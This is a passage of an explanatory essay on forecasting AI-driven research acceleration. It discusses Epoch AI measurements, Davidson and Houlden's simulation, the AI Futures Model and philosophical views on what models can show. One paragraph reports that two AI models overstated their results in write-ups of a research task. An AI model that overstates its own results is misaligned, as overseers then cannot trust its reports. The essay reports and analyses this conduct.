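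Changes in programmers' output are similarly hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimated how long a day's work by contributors to one software project would have taken without AI. The share of unusually productive days rose steeply from late 2025 to mid-2026. Epoch AI considers this suggestive evidence, but not proof, that AI caused the increase, because nobody observed the same programmers working without AI, and AI judges made the time estimates.

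In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested models' ability to have new ideas. It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

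This test is relevant to research taste in the AI Futures Model and to whether the starting condition of Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher, and in this test AI couldn't replace the people who had invented the method. The test covered only one problem, though, and a model that fails to find a major new method may still speed up a lot of ordinary research.

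The two results are compatible because AI can take over many of a researcher's daily tasks before it can supply the ideas that make those tasks worth doing. An equation with a single number for AI labour can't represent that difference. The AI Futures Model improves on this by using separate numbers for coding and research taste, but it still needs an estimate of how quickly taste gets better.

None of these measurements gives the value of r for AI researchers or the distance to the limits of software.

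### What a simulation can show

Davidson and Houlden's program shows that diminishing returns, a fixed stock of chips and a limit on software do not together rule out an intelligence explosion. The program includes all three, and many of its runs still produce years of progress in a single year. This result is about what follows from certain assumptions, and it holds even if every number in the program is wrong.

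Simulations also show which inputs deserve the most attention. In Davidson and Houlden's program, the initial speed-up scales the whole timetable. In the first version of the AI Futures Model, one uncertain input could move the date by twenty-one years. Seeing this weakness helped the forecasters find a better way to estimate the date.

Philosophers have studied how much models in other fields tell us about the real world, and the same question applies here to AI. The economist Robert Sugden describes theoretical models as "credible worlds". One of his examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins of two kinds move around a board whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even when the threshold is low enough for coins to stay where they are in a minority, the board tends to separate into large blocks of each kind. The model is much simpler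 than any real city, but it describes a world that could exist and that resembles ours in relevant ways. Sugden argues that we can reason from such a world to a real city much as we reason from one real city to another.

By this standard, the world in Davidson and Houlden's model is fairly credible in outline. Researchers improve software, better software supplies more labour, and ideas get harder to find. It is reasonable to infer from this that a software explosion is a real possibility, but much less reasonable to infer that it has a 60 percent chance. Similarly, nobody would use Schelling's board to predict what percentage of a street's residents will move next year.

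Precise forecasts require the right form of equation, and an error there can be harder to notice than a wrong input. The philosopher Roman Frigg and his co-authors illustrate this with imaginary fish in a pond. A forecaster predicts next year's population with a slightly wrong equation, whose error over a single year is at most about half a percent of the pond's capacity. The forecaster allows for uncertainty about the starting population by simulating many possible values. Within a few years, the resulting probabilities are badly wrong. Running more simulations doesn't help, because they all use the same faulty equation.

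The equations for AI generally aren't chaotic like the fish equation, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, but their form still matters a great deal. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling, and acknowledge that this could be too aggressive or too conservative. In the example where r starts at 1.2, twenty-five doublings take about 50 times as long as the first one. Changing one line of the program so that r stays at 1.2 until software reaches its limit reduces this to 17 times, making the explosion about three times faster with the same inputs.

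Davidson and Houlden's treatment of computing power matters even more. Their program sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power at 1. If the two have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, 900 times as much thinking multiplies research effort by 30, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the same increase would less than double it. Their wide range for the initial speed-up allows for some of this, but every later step of the program still uses an elasticity of 1.

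The AI Futures Project tends to answer objections by turning them into inputs for its models. When critics argued that AI would learn slowly wherever real-world experience is hard to get, it replied that it saw no reason to assume such a limit, and that how much AI learns from a given amount of data is another number in its models. That reply is fair when an input can represent the objection, but not when the equations leave out the process involved, as von Foerster's left out parents choosing to have fewer children. Both simulations also treat progress as smooth rather than as a series of rounds with a minimum length, and changing the value of r can't correct for that.

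Forecasters can test the form of an equation only by comparing its predictions with data they didn't use to build it. The AI Futures Model did poorly on such a test in November 2026, though it was a single test and METR's measurement is uncertain. No one has tested Davidson and Houlden's program this way, because no company has yet fully automated its research.

### Simulating an equation and testing real AI

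People also use the word "simulation" for placing an AI in an artificial environment to see what it does, as Epoch AI did with its research problem. The answers of 15 percent and 2 percent depended on what two real systems could do, so nobody could have worked them out from Epoch AI's assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's program contains no AI. It represents AI researchers as a number that rises in proportion to another number, so it can't reveal whether they would choose poor experiments or exaggerate their results.

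Tests on real systems have the opposite limitation, since they apply only to systems that exist. A forecaster still needs an equation to say what follows if AI becomes ten times better at research. Simulations can help to choose the tests. The initial speed-up matters a great deal in Davidson and Houlden's program, so a company could learn a lot by giving its newest model to a random half of its research teams and comparing what the two groups achieve over several months. This would measure directly how much the model helps, instead of relying on polls of researchers. Repeating the trial with each new model would show how quickly the help grows. It still wouldn't show how much further software can improve, because that depends on methods nobody has found yet.
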